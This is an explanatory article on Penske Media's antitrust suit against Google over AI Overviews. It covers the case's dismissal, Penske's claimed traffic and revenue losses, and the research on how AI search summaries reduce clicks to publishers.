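# Penske Media's lawsuit against Google over AI Overviews and lost publisher traffic

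## Penske Media, Google's AI Overviews and the course of the case

*Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC* is an antitrust lawsuit over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates with one of its language models and shows above the ordinary search results. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, sued Google and its parent, Alphabet, on 12 September 2025 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Penske said that Google built the summaries from its articles without paying for them, and that people who read a summary often had no reason to visit the article. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit on 30 September 2026, before the two sides exchanged evidence.

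### The publisher and what a visit is worth

The plaintiffs were Penske Media and fourteen subsidiaries. According to Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025), the subsidiaries publish Rolling Stone, Variety, The Hollywood Reporter, Billboard, Deadline, IndieWire, Gold Derby, VIBE, Artforum, ARTnews, the fashion daily WWD, the apparel trade paper Sourcing Journal, the sports-business site Sportico and a group of women's lifestyle sites that includes SheKnows. Billboard dates from 1894 and Variety from 1905, but Penske Media dates only from 2003. The company says it employs nearly 800 people in publishing and has more than 120 million visitors a month in the United States and nearly double that worldwide. By its own figures, which don't cover every title, Rolling Stone has the most page views, about 87 million a month, followed by Variety with 78 million, Billboard with 55 million and Deadline with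 49 million.

Much of this material is free to read, and Penske earns money when readers visit. For example, on 23 July 2025, the day after Ozzy Osbourne died, Rolling Stone published "Ozzy and Me", in which the music journalist Kory Grow drew on more than 20 interviews with the singer. Google finds such a page with Googlebot, a program that follows links from page to page and collects text, headings and images. A site can block Googlebot with an instruction in a file called robots.txt, but Penske's sites allow it. Google keeps a copy of the page in its search index, a database of page contents and addresses. When someone searches for "The Real Ozzy Osbourne", Google's ranking algorithms search the index for the most relevant pages and place Grow's article at the top of the ordinary results. When the person clicks, rollingstone.com loads the article with advertisements, and Penske typically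 earns a little for each one shown. The page also links to other Rolling Stone pieces, so one click from Google can lead to several page views.

Publishers also earn affiliate revenue, a commission on purchases readers make through links in an article, which requires the same click followed by a purchase. Penske's example is a July 2025 Rolling Stone review of the best-sounding wireless earbuds, with links to Amazon, Best Buy and other shops. Subscriptions depend on visits less directly. Nine of the titles put some of their articles behind a paywall, and Penske Media argues that people usually want to read a few pieces before they pay for more, so losing casual visitors eventually reduces subscriptions. Penske earns nothing from any of these sources when a reader gets all they wanted from Google's own page.

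Penske says roughly half of all traffic to its sites comes from Google. It also says it could not replace lost search visitors through social media, because people who search are already looking for a particular subject. Penske gives Googlebot access to its sites and Google sends visitors, without either company paying the other. In 2020, Google described this arrangement as a "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web". Much of the lawsuit came to depend on whether the exchange was a bargain in the legal sense or just how search engines work.

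### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google uses publishers' text in two different ways to produce an AI Overview, and Penske objected to both.

The first is training, which happens in advance. Google repeatedly passes a very large body of text, with some of the words hidden, through a language model. Each time, software compares the model's predictions with the real words and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to shrink the difference. After enough rounds, the model can continue a text fluently, answer questions and summarise a document. Google may then fine-tune it with further rounds on particular kinds of writing, or with feedback from people.

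The second is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, which happens when somebody asks a question. According to Penske Media, Google's system copies relevant pages from the search index, adds their text to the question and feeds both to the model, which then writes an answer.

A model that finished training before July 2025 has nothing from the Osbourne article in its parameters, but it can summarise the article as soon as the page is in the index, because grounding supplies the text. So for a publisher that depends on entertainment news, grounding is the use that competes with its current stories. Training matters too, because it gives the model the ability to write the summary, but no single article contributes much to that ability. Grounding draws on the same index as the ordinary search results, so a publisher cannot easily allow one and refuse the other.

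Penske's evidence about training is indirect, because Google has not said exactly what text it used for its current models. Google has said that 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, an older model, came from C4, a filtered copy of a large part of the web. A 2024 study by another publisher, Ziff Davis, found Penske's sites among the largest news and media sources in C4. Penske infers that the newer models learned from the same material and more, which seems likely.

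As evidence of grounding, Penske Media reproduces an AI Overview that paraphrased a WWD article, which was the top ordinary result for that search. The overview showed no link to WWD until the reader expanded it. Clicking the link card then opened excerpts on Google's own page, and the reader needed further clicks to reach the article.

For about a decade before AI Overviews, Google had been answering some questions on its results page with featured snippets, which are passages copied from websites. The AI version began in May 2023 as an experiment called Search Generative Experience, which most people had to switch on. In March 2024 Google began testing it on a small share of US searches by people who had not opted in. On 14 May 2024 it renamed the product AI Overviews and launched it across the United States, expecting to reach more than a billion people worldwide by the end of the year.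 That August it extended the summaries to Americans who were not signed in to a Google account. In March 2025 Google introduced AI Mode as an experiment, a search option that answers with generated text in place of the usual results page, and it opened AI Mode to all US users in May.

### The August 2024 monopoly ruling

In August 2024, before AI Overviews reached signed-out users, Mehta ruled against Google in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the federal government had brought in 2020. He found that general search services are a distinct market, that Google has monopoly power in it, and that Google had illegally maintained that power through exclusive distribution agreements. Under these agreements with browser makers such as Apple and Mozilla, Android phone makers and the big US wireless carriers, Google paid out $26.3 billion in 2021. Google handled 89.2% of search queries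 overall and 94.9% on mobile devices, compared with 5.5% and 1.3% for Microsoft's Bing.

Penske had good reason to build on the earlier ruling, because most of its claims required it to show that Google has market power. Showing this normally takes economists, a great deal of data and years of litigation. That work had already been done in the earlier case, and since the new case also went to Mehta, Penske could cite his own findings to him. Google's high market shares also supported Penske's central allegation, that publishers could not afford to leave Google.

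But the finding covered less than Penske needed. In 2024 Mehta condemned Google's payments for default placement on phones and browsers. He did not hold that Google gathered or used publishers' articles unlawfully. *Judge rules Google must share some search data and end exclusive distribution* (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) reported his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, issued ten days before Penske sued. He barred the exclusive deals but let Google keep its Chrome browser. The government had also asked him to give publishers more control over Google's use of their content. Mehta refused, partly because the request "does not fit the wrong" and partly because the government had not built a factual record on the point. He wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

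The 2024 ruling is not final because both sides have appealed. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### From complaint to dismissal

Penske's 101-page complaint, filed in September 2025, made six claims. Two alleged reciprocal dealing, or refusing to sell a customer one thing unless the customer supplies another in return. Three concerned different forms of monopolisation, and the last was unjust enrichment, a state-law claim to recover a benefit that another party unfairly kept. In a press statement carried by the Columbia Journalism Review, Google spokesperson José Castañeda called the claims "meritless" and said that AI Overviews lead people to use search more, creating new opportunities for websites.

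Google first moved to dismiss on 6 November 2025, according to the case listing in The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026) dates the motion to October but gives no day. Penske responded by amending its complaint. It had done so by 4 December 2025, when the legal news service MLex published *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025). The new complaint added a claim of tying, which means supplying one product only to those who also take a second, separate product. Penske alleged that Google tied AI Overviews to its general search product.

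An amended complaint replaces the original, so Google had to file a new motion to dismiss, which it did on 12 January 2026. This time it asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would bar Penske from bringing the same claims again. MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Penske, other publishers and their lawyers "are now on their fourth complaint challenging the same alleged conduct". According to the summary of the motion in Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*, Google argued that its conduct was a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms.

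Penske filed its opposition on 12 February 2026. According to PPC Land's report on the brief, Penske replied that it was objecting to the conditions Google attached to the two companies' existing dealings, not trying to make Google deal with anyone.

On 20 March 2026 Mehta dismissed an older suit against Google by two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google* (2026). This was a bad sign for Penske because that suit also contained claims about AI Overviews. Penske and Chegg, an online education company with a similar case before Mehta, asked for a hearing to explain how their cases differed. They wrote that their claims and briefs departed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss US*,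 2026). Mehta denied the request in early May, calling the motion "unnecessary" because he would set argument himself if he needed it (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument in Google AI*, 2026).

Judge Mehta heard the lawyers on 25 August 2026. The public account comes mostly from Jason Kint, who runs a trade association of online publishers and so has a side in the dispute. According to Kint's posts, which Search Engine Journal collected, Google's lawyers called AI Overviews a "product improvement" and the old exchange of content for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing". Mehta replied that the situation "all seems really unfair", described the improvement as built "on the backs of the publishers", and said that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". Search Engine Journal concluded that the case might well survive.

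The case lasted another five weeks. On 30 September Mehta dismissed Penske's suit and Chegg's in the same ruling, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) takes that line from Reuters. The passage that drew most attention concerned the exchange of content for traffic. Penske had described an expectation that Google would send it readers, and *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes Mehta's reply that "an expectation is not an agreement". If Kint's account is right, Mehta found the situation unfair but still concluded that antitrust law gave Penske no claim, which is consistent because unfairness to a supplier is not by itself an antitrust violation.

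### What a judge decides on a motion to dismiss

In deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge must take the complaint's factual allegations as true, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decide whether the alleged conduct would be a legal wrong. The judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. So Mehta had to assume, for example, that Penske's affiliate revenue had fallen by more than a third from its peak and that fewer referrals from Google were the reason. He could not dismiss the suit just because he doubted the figures or thought Google had a better explanation for them.

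The judge did not have to accept Penske's legal labels. He could accept as fact that Google sent visitors to Rolling Stone and still reject the legal conclusion that this was one half of a "reciprocal deal." The facts also have to make the claim plausible, not merely possible, a standard the Supreme Court set in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. In that case, also an antitrust case, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territory. The Court held that showing the companies had behaved alike was not enough to suggest an agreement.

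Google said that AI Overviews improved its search engine. Penske replied that this claim raised, at most, a factual dispute, which a judge should not settle so early in the case, according to PPC Land.

A judge at this stage also works from the complaint as written, and a plaintiff cannot fill a gap in it with a new theory in a later brief. The Helena publishers had this problem when they opposed Google's motion and acknowledged that they had "inartfully pled" part of their tying claim, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*. Penske had at least put its tying claim into an amended complaint before Google's second motion, and its February brief asked to amend again if Mehta was inclined to dismiss anything.

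If Google's motion had failed, the case would have moved to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Penske could then have sought Google's internal records on how AI Overviews affect publisher traffic, and Google could have checked Penske's claimed losses against Penske's own books.

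## The traffic and revenue Penske said it had lost

Because the case ended before discovery, the public knows about Penske's losses only from the company's court papers. Penske said that by the end of 2024, its affiliate revenue from search had fallen by more than a third from its peak. This is the only one of the three figures it gave about its own business that measures a loss. Penske blamed fewer referrals from Google. But AI Overviews were still spreading at the end of 2024, so they probably don't explain the whole decline. Google was also changing how it ranked publishers' shopping pages that year.

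### Penske's own figures

In its complaint, Penske Media said that Google supplied about half of all visits to its sites and almost all of those from search engines. These figures measure Penske's dependence on Google rather than the traffic it lost.

Penske also measured coverage, the share of searches returning Penske links that also show an AI Overview. It said that coverage rose "dramatically" between late 2024 and early 2025, to about 20%, and would probably keep rising. It did not give the starting level, list the keywords it tracked, or say how high its links ranked in those searches. The ranking matters because a link near the bottom of the page attracts few clicks, so Penske loses little traffic when an AI Overview appears above it.

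The affiliate figure covers all of Penske's titles and counts only "organic" revenue, which normally means revenue from visitors who arrive through unpaid search results. Penske called the fall "a result of decreased referrals from Google Search", but did not say in that passage that AI Overviews caused the whole decrease.

Some press reports strengthened Penske's claim. Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google, says AI Overviews hurt revenue, traffic* describes Penske as directly blaming AI Overviews for the drop. MediaPost's *'Rolling Stone' Owner Sues Google, Alleges AI Overviews Hurt Revenue, Traffic* dates the drop to "since the end of 2024", but Penske wrote "by the end of 2024". The change moves the loss into 2025, when AI Overviews were more common, and makes the link to them look closer than it does in Penske's wording.

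Penske also alleged "significant declines in clicks" since Google began rolling out AI Overviews, along with fewer appearances in search results. It gave no figure for either and described the overall harm only as "millions of dollars".

### Four examples of Google's answers

Penske illustrated the problem with four of its articles, two that Google paraphrased in AI Overviews and two in AI Mode. In the WWD example described earlier, readers saw no link to the source until they expanded the AI Overview. In the Rolling Stone example, Google again paraphrased the article that ranked first in the ordinary results. The ordinary link still appeared, but below the summary, and a reader satisfied with the summary had little reason to click it.

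In AI Mode, Google paraphrased a Hollywood Reporter article about the winners of the MTV Video Music Awards. Readers who only wanted to know who won didn't need to open the article. AI Mode also has no ordinary results page, so readers who wanted more had no top-ranked link below the paraphrase.

The last example was a June 2025 Deadline report about a new Tastemade channel on the streaming service Pluto TV. The link to Deadline appeared right next to AI Mode's answer, but Penske said the answer already contained most of the article. This example is less typical than the others because Penske had asked about that particular article, whereas most people search for a subject.

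The examples make it plausible that Google's answers can replace a short factual article. A long piece like "Ozzy and Me" would be harder to replace, since much of its appeal is in how it is told. But Penske picked the examples, and they don't show how many readers stopped at the answer. The AI Mode examples also can't help explain the affiliate losses, because Google didn't introduce AI Mode until March 2025.

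### From fewer clicks to less reporting

Penske argued that it loses income when a reader gets an answer from the summary on Google's page and doesn't click. It described a "downward spiral" in which it then spends less on reporting, attracts fewer readers as a result, and loses more income.

The early steps in Penske's argument have the best support. Penske quoted a 2023 presentation in which Marc Najork, a scientist at Google's AI lab DeepMind, wrote that direct answers "reduce search referral traffic", mostly on searches for information. If visits fall, advertising income falls almost automatically.

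Penske's claims about the later effects were mostly predictions. It alleged that digital publishers had laid off staff and some had closed. It said that shrinking revenue "may" force hard choices in its own newsrooms, and that it might no longer make sense to send writers around the world to cover events.

Penske also argued that it couldn't replace the readers it had lost with visitors from other sources. It said social media doesn't bring people who are already looking for something, and cited Mehta's 2024 finding that no user could confuse a general search engine with a social media site. Penske said direct visits were no substitute either, because a reader has to know both the site's address and that the site covers the subject.

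This is convincing for occasional visitors, such as shoppers who would never think of Rolling Stone when buying earbuds, but less so for people in the film business who check Deadline or Variety every day. About half of Penske's visits come from somewhere other than Google, so the company has other ways of reaching readers, even if they can't replace search.

### What the figures leave out

Penske did not say how many visits or dollars it had lost in total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one-third fall in affiliate revenue seriously hurt the company or affected only a small part of its business.

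Penske also didn't say when affiliate revenue peaked. If it peaked in 2021, for example, when the pandemic had pushed a lot of shopping online, much of the fall could have happened before AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024. A peak in the spring of 2024 would fit Penske's explanation much better.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of click-through rates with and without an AI Overview for searches in which Penske's link ranked first. Penske's coverage figure implies that it could tell the two kinds of search apart. It may have withheld such data because traffic and revenue figures are commercially sensitive and a complaint only has to be plausible.

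A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews alone are unlikely to account for the affiliate fall. Suppose that:

- AI Overviews appear on 20% of the searches that return Penske links.
- Those searches would otherwise bring in as many clicks as the rest.
- Each summary removes 34.5% of the clicks, the largest loss for a top-ranked result in a study that Penske cited.

Penske would then lose 0.20 × 0.345, or about 7%, of its visits from Google, which is about 3.5% of all its visits. Even if nobody who saw a summary clicked, the loss would be only 20% of visits from Google. These losses are too small to explain a fall of more than a third in affiliate revenue on their own. Summaries could have appeared on a much larger share of shopping searches, visitors could have bought less, or Google could have sent fewer visitors for other reasons.

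Penske's own evidence suggests that AI Overviews appeared less often on shopping searches than on other searches, though it doesn't rule out the opposite. Penske cited a May 2025 study by the marketing company Semrush, which found that nearly 90% of the searches that trigger an AI Overview are informational. It also cited Mehta's finding that 80% of Google searches are noncommercial. The two categories don't match exactly, but the one loss that Penske measured was probably in a part of its business where AI Overviews were less common. Its advertising income from entertainment news would have been a better test, but Penske gave no figure for that.

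### Fewer appearances in search results

Penske alleged declines in visits and in "search impressions," the number of times its links appeared in search results. AI Overviews don't easily explain the alleged drop in impressions, because a summary above the results doesn't remove the links below it.

The number of clicks is the number of impressions multiplied by the click-through rate. If a Rolling Stone link appears 1,000 times and 5% of searchers click, Rolling Stone gets 50 visits. A summary that lowers the click-through rate to 4% would reduce this to 40. Rolling Stone would also get 40 visits if the click-through rate stayed at 5% but Google ranked the page lower and the link appeared only 800 times. Penske would lose 10 visits in either case, but the summary would cause only the first loss.

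AI Overviews could still reduce impressions indirectly, because a reader satisfied by one may not run a second search in which a Penske link could have appeared. AI Mode has a more direct effect because it replaces the results page altogether, but it can only have mattered from 2025. The fall in impressions in 2024 seems more likely to have come mainly from lower rankings or from fewer searches for the subjects Penske covers. Penske's filings don't give enough detail to tell which.

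### Google's crackdown on publishers' shopping pages

Google's policy against what it calls site reputation abuse, announced in March 2024, is a specific reason to suspect rankings. The policy covers websites that publish outside material, such as coupons or product reviews, to take advantage of their own high ranking. Tobitt (2024), in *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue*, reported that Google penalised hundreds of voucher-code sections that May. In November, shortly before Black Friday, Google extended the policy to cases involving the publisher's own staff. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), neither affiliate content nor freelance writing breaks the rule by itself.

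Some shopping sections lost their rankings months before the November change. GSQi's *A nightmare on affiliate street* describes heavy drops at AP News's Buyline and Time's Time Stamped on 18 July, and at Fortune Recommends on 11 October. Fortune's section soon lost 67% of its search visibility. Also in October, Google said its ranking systems try to identify parts of a site that are "independent or starkly different from the main content", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Downgrading Rankings Of Content Starkly Different From Main Content* (2024) reported. A shopping section could therefore lose readers without a formal penalty.

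eMarketer's *Google updates rules on product-review site rankings in search* reported that visits to CNN Underscored and the Wall Street Journal's Buy Side were down more than 25% in January 2025 from a year earlier. But Trisolute News Dashboard's *Deal or no deal*, which tracked search visibility from November 2024 to February 2025, found that New York Magazine's The Strategist did well throughout and the New York Times's Wirecutter recovered quickly from a brief dip.

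None of these accounts names a Penske title among the sites that lost rankings. But the lists are incomplete, since Barry Adams, a search consultant, told Tobitt that Google had penalised "dozens, perhaps even hundreds" of publishers' sites. Rolling Stone was an obvious candidate for a penalty because its RS Recommends section reviews electronics and lifestyle products, which have little to do with music journalism. In February 2024 HouseFresh, a site that reviews air purifiers, complained that Rolling Stone was among the big publishers at the top of Google's results for the best air purifiers for pet hair. Rolling Stone therefore had the kind of ranking that other publishers lost later that year, but there is no direct evidence that it lost its own.

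Penske's account of its losses doesn't mention the policy. If the policy did hurt Penske, the company would still be right that it lost affiliate revenue because Google sent fewer visitors, but the drop in visitors would have come from a ranking decision that Penske did not sue over.

Penske has also given another possible reason for a fall in its advertising income. In a separate lawsuit in New York, Penske and its subsidiary SheMedia say that Google monopolised the technology for selling online ads and so depressed the prices publishers receive, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). The two lawsuits are compatible, because ad income depends on the number of ads shown and the price of each. But to show how much of a fall in ad income came from AI Overviews, Penske would need to separate the effect of lost visits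 from that of lower prices.

### Later filings and Google's reply

Penske could have filled some of these gaps when it amended its complaint in late 2025. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), a brief filed that February, draws on the new complaint to describe the harm to its business. That section adds a statistic about Google searches in general from the web analytics company Similarweb, but no new number for Penske's own visits or revenue. It now describes the harm as "declines in click-through rates" while coverage was growing. That fits the theory about AI Overviews much better than falling impressions do, but Penske still didn't say how large the declines were.

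Penske Media also told Mehta that Google did not dispute the loss of search traffic. This is weak evidence of the loss, because Google had to argue as if Penske's facts were true. According to The Fashion Law's summary, Google argued in its motion that fewer clicks for Penske would not be an injury that antitrust law covers. On causation, Penske cited a 2001 appeals court decision that a plaintiff "need not exhaust all possible alternative sources of injury" to show that it suffered one. Rival explanations such as the shopping-page policy therefore mattered less at this stage than they would have at trial, where Penske would have needed evidence of how much it had lost because of AI Overviews.

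In public, Google defended AI Overviews without discussing Penske's figures. Google spokesperson Castañeda said that the company sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day and that AI Overviews send traffic "to a greater diversity of sites", according to Axios' *Penske Media sues Google over AI summaries* (2025). Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, declined to discuss the details of the suit but said that users increasingly want "contextual answers and summaries". He added that Google would not abandon links and still wanted to drive people to valuable content, Search Engine Land reported. A month before the suit, Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, had written that total clicks from search to websites were "relatively stable", but Penske objected that she offered no statistics.

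Even if all of this is true, Penske could have lost many readers. If total clicks are steady and Google now spreads them over more sites, established publishers may well be getting fewer. Google could have answered Penske more directly with its own records of clicks on Penske's links, but neither Castañeda nor Erickson cited them.

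## What outside studies show about AI Overviews and clicks

Penske gave no click-through rates of its own for searches with and without an AI Overview, so its complaint relied on outside research. Most of that research compared searches that showed a summary with searches that did not, or compared traffic across different periods. Neither comparison can show that the summaries caused the difference. Better evidence came in early 2026, after Penske sued, when two researchers hid AI Overviews from randomly chosen people. They found that the summaries reduce clicks to other websites by nearly 40% on searches where they appear. Penske's basic claim about lost clicks is therefore very likely true, but the effect is too small to explain the fall in its affiliate revenue.

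### Comparing searches with and without a summary

The best-known study in the complaint is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which they had agreed to let an app record. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without.

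Pew had the address of each results page but not its contents, so in April it ran every search again and collected the results. Google may have changed some pages in the meantime, so Pew probably misclassified some searches. Random mistakes of this kind would usually shrink the gap between the two click rates, not create it. If someone had clicked a link that was gone from the page by April, Pew would also have counted that click as leaving Google for an unrelated site, which may be one reason both rates are so low.

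A bigger problem is that Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than others. In Pew's data, they appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of those with ten words or more, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types "variety" probably wants Variety's website and will click on it regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks when the Oscars start only wants a time and might not have clicked even before AI Overviews existed. Some of the gap between the 15% and 8% click rates could therefore come from differences in what people searched for. PPC Land reported that Google made a similar objection, complaining of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

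Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a statistical model to the same browsing data. The model controlled for a search's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The gap remained, though it narrowed as searches got longer. The model's coefficients imply that, other things being equal, the odds of a click were about 48% lower with a summary for a one-word search and about 38% lower for a ten-word search. But three features of the wording are a crude guide to what somebody wants, and the researchers say their data cannot support a causal claim.

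Penske took its most specific number, a 34.5% loss of clicks for the top result, from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Law, in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%*, published in April 2025, compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an AI Overview in March 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. The data came from Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, and covered desktop searches only. The calculation goes as follows:

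- For the terms with an AI Overview, the top result's click-through rate fell from 7.3% in March 2024, before the US launch, to 2.6% a year later.
- For the comparison terms, it fell from 5.6% to 3.1%.
- If the first group had fallen in the same proportion as the second, its rate would have been 7.3% × (3.1 ÷ 5.6), or about 4.0%.
- The actual 2.6% is about 34.5% below that, using unrounded figures.

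This design is better than a simple comparison because following the same terms over time removes any lasting difference between the two groups. But it assumes that, without AI Overviews, both groups would have lost the same proportion of their clicks. The comparison terms lost 45%, which is more than the loss Law attributes to the summaries. If the first group would have lost 55% of its clicks without AI Overviews, their estimated effect would shrink from 34.5% to about 21%. If it would have lost less than 45%, the estimate would grow.

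Ahrefs repeated the analysis with data from December 2023 and December 2025. Law's *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* puts the estimated loss for the top result at 58%, up from the earlier estimate, with smaller losses further down the page, falling to 19.4% at position ten. The effect may well have grown, but the second comparison spans two years instead of one, so other changes had more time to affect clicks.

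The complaint also cites two predictions made before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, so neither measures the feature's effect. According to Penske Media, the research company Gartner predicted in February 2024 that traditional search volume would drop 25% by 2026, and Raptive, which provides services to online publishers, predicted that search traffic would fall by 20% to 60%.

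### Traffic reports from publishers

Penske cited two sources on visits, which are what publishers earn money from. One was a survey by Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade association that Jason Kint runs. In *Facts*, Kint (2025) reported that the median member company received 10% fewer visits from Google search over eight weeks in May and June 2025 than a year earlier. News brands lost 7% and other brands 14%. The 14% figure is probably the closer match for Penske, whose titles mostly cover entertainment and fashion.

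Only 19 companies took part, out of about 40 members according to Digiday. Digital Content Next did not name them, but Tobitt (2025) reported in *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* that they included "major national newsrooms" and "global entertainment brands". Companies that had lost traffic may have been keener to answer. The survey also had no comparison group. Most of its baseline period came after AI Overviews launched in the US on 14 May 2024, so it covers a year in which they spread rather than their introduction. Penske cited Digiday's article about the survey for losses "in the 10-25% range", but Kint put most of the declines between 1% and 25%.

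The other source was Cloudflare, an internet security company that handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reported that Google sent the company's news-related customers 9% fewer visitors in March 2025 than in January, and 15% fewer in April. January is a poor baseline for news because it included Donald Trump's inauguration and the Los Angeles fires. Cloudflare dates the start of the decline to February, before the broad US rollout of AI Mode in May, although Penske said the two coincided. In June, after the rollout, referrals were 9% below January's level, a smaller drop than April's.

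Wider traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites they include. Visits from search to 1,000 websites fell 6.7%, from 12 billion in June 2024 to 11.2 billion in June 2025, according to Similarweb figures reported by Digiday (2025). CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites a Similarweb estimate that worldwide search traffic had fallen 15% in a year. Individual publishers have reported much larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in the worst case in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026).

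None of these figures can separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes, such as ranking changes, a quieter news year or people asking ChatGPT instead of searching, but they are still useful for checking the scale of the losses. Total search traffic seems to have fallen by roughly 5% to 15% at many publishers by mid-2025, far less than the losses that Pew and Ahrefs found on individual searches. This gap would be expected if most searches still showed no summary.

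### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Researchers can separate the effect of a summary from the effect of the kind of question by randomly choosing who sees the summary among similar people asking similar questions. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with a browser extension in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and tracked each person's searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

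Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. The Overview therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. It also raised the share of searches that ended with no outside click from 54% to 72%. When there was no Overview for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), which suggests that they were comparable. In a June revision based on slightly fewer searches, the estimated loss was 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

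The experiment also helps to settle the dispute over Pew's method. Pew compared searches that showed a summary with searches that didn't, without controlling for the kind of question. The same comparison within the experiment's control group shows 40% fewer clicks with a summary (0.38 per search, against 0.63 without). The randomised comparison shows 38% fewer. So in this sample, the kind of question explains almost none of the gap, and Google's objection to Pew, although reasonable in principle, probably mattered little in practice.

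The effect on clicks seems to depend heavily on the summary's position. When the summary appeared above all the ordinary results, as it usually did, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When it appeared lower down, Agarwal and Sen found no effect. Google chose the position, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of search involved. With a summary at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result fell 48%, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. That drop lies between Ahrefs' two estimates for the top result, and it is directly relevant to Penske's complaint that Google was paraphrasing articles that already ranked first.

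The type of search may matter too. In the June revision, the loss was large for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. PPC Land reported effects indistinguishable from zero for searches aimed at a particular website and for those aimed at a purchase or similar transaction. Those groups were small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

The study's main limitation is that its participants were paid volunteers who used Chrome on a desktop computer and browsed fairly often. It did not cover phones, where a summary can fill most of the screen. It also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether people's habits change over a year or two. The experiment measured clicks to all outside websites together, so it cannot show how many clicks any one publisher lost or how much money was involved.

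Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches. But many in the group removed the extension or found ways around it, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory. According to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, a second experiment, released in August 2026 by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, also found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving the user's experience.

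Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the Agarwal and Sen experiment supplies the evidence Mehta found missing in September 2025, when he refused to give publishers more control and noted that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". That is a fair point about the government's case, but the experiment would have helped Penske less, because Mehta already had to assume that Penske's account of its lost traffic was true. Agarwal and Sen say in their summary of the research that it does not establish an antitrust violation.

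### Wikipedia as a natural experiment

Researchers can sometimes get close to random assignment when a product launches at different times in different places. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but had not made them a default feature in Germany or France by the end of that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this delay in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) to study Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of the visitors each article receives from search engines. They compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles from December 2023 to December 2024. This comparison removes much of the effect of changing interests, because a new film, for example, should increase visits to an actor's article in every language.

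In one study, search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to German Wikipedia and 4.82% relative to French Wikipedia, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. Each comparison used about half a million pairs of articles.

These losses are much smaller than the 38% Agarwal and Sen found, but they measured only searches where a summary appeared. The Wikipedia figure averages over all search visits to the English edition, including those from searches with no summary and from other search engines. Only about 40% of the edition's traffic comes from the United States.

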